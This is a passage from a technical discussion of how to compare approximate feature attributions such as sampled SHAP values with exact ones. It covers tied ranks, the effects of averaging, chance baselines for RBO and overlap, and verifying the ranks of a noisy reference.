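Tau, RBO and overlap don't change when the two attributions are swapped, but a fair comparison still treats the exact attribution differently. It goes first in KL divergence, it determines which features count as relevant, and a tie in it means the features really are equally important. A top-k comparison should therefore not split a tie in the exact ranking. In the example, C and D are tied, so $k=3$ would penalise an approximation for choosing D if the software had put C in the exact top three. Using $k=2$ or $k=4$ avoids this.

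Agreement between repeated runs cannot replace comparison with exact attributions. SHAP fills in missing features with values from a sample of background data. Hwang and colleagues replaced this sample with cluster centres, which made repeated runs much more alike. But the centres represent a different distribution and so define different Shapley values. For a decision tree on the credit-scoring data, 89% of the cluster-based attributions exceeded the top-3 threshold when compared with attributions based on all the training data. Only 6% of the attributions from random samples did, although these varied more from run to run.

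### Averages and chance

When each user sees the explanation of one decision, the comparison should cover one decision at a time. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues and *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* compare importance scores for a whole dataset, which suits questions about the model in general but can hide errors in single explanations. If an approximation overrates a feature by 0.2 in one decision and underrates it by 0.2 in the next, the errors cancel in the average.

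Averaging agreement scores can also hide differences, as the possible sign changes in Schoenegger and Roth's data illustrate. Even closely related measures can disagree after averaging. Suppose one approximation identifies one of the top two features in each of two decisions, while another identifies both in one decision and neither in the other. Both have a mean overlap of 0.5, but their mean Jaccard similarities are 0.33 and 0.5, respectively. Reporting the share of decisions below an acceptable level of agreement, as well as the mean, shows these differences.

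A chance baseline belongs next to each average, especially when decisions differ in their number of features. For top-k overlap it is $k/n$. For RBO, Hwang and colleagues set the persistence to $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of features. The expected score of a random order is then

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n$$

which is 0.67 for five features and 0.63 for 100. This rule nearly removes the effect of length on the chance score, but at the cost of most of the emphasis on the top. With 100 features, depths 1 to 10 would carry less than 10% of the weight.

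A random order is also an easy baseline to beat. A Mallows model gives a stricter one, the score expected from an order that is only slightly wrong. The evaluator still has to choose how wrong that order should be, and Hwang and colleagues chose a range that matched the variation they had observed.

### Noise in the reference

If exact scores are unavailable and the reference is a long sampling run, some of its ranks may be wrong, and an approximation could be penalized for ordering two features correctly. Goldwasser and Hooker's procedure checks which top ranks are reliable. It tests whether the top feature's score is significantly higher than every other score, then tests the second feature against the remaining ones, and so on until a test fails. At an error rate of 5%, the ranks it verifies are all correct with a probability of at least 95%.

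The procedure sometimes verifies only a few ranks. On a credit dataset with 20 features and a 5% error rate, it could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. At a 20% error rate, it typically verified two ranks.

The main obstacle is the gap between neighbouring scores. To separate two features with estimated scores $\hat\varphi_i$ and $\hat\varphi_j$, each needs about

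$$n'=\left(\frac{z}{\hat\varphi_i-\hat\varphi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

samples, where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of single samples and $z$ is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. With scores of 0.12 and 0.10 and standard deviations of 0.2, that is about 770 samples per feature. Halving the gap quadruples the number, and no number of samples is enough for two features that are exactly equal.

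A researcher can treat the unverified ranks as ties, limit the comparison to the verified ranks, or make two independent long runs and compare them with each other. If the tau between the two runs is 0.9, an approximation that also reaches 0.9 against one of them is about as close to that run as another long run would be.

Goldwasser and Hooker's guarantee assumes unbiased estimates with independent, normally distributed errors. Sampled Shapley values approximately meet these assumptions, but an early-stopped FFA does not, because its enumeration doesn't draw AXps at random. Their procedure therefore cannot be used to verify the ranks in a reference FFA stopped after two hours.
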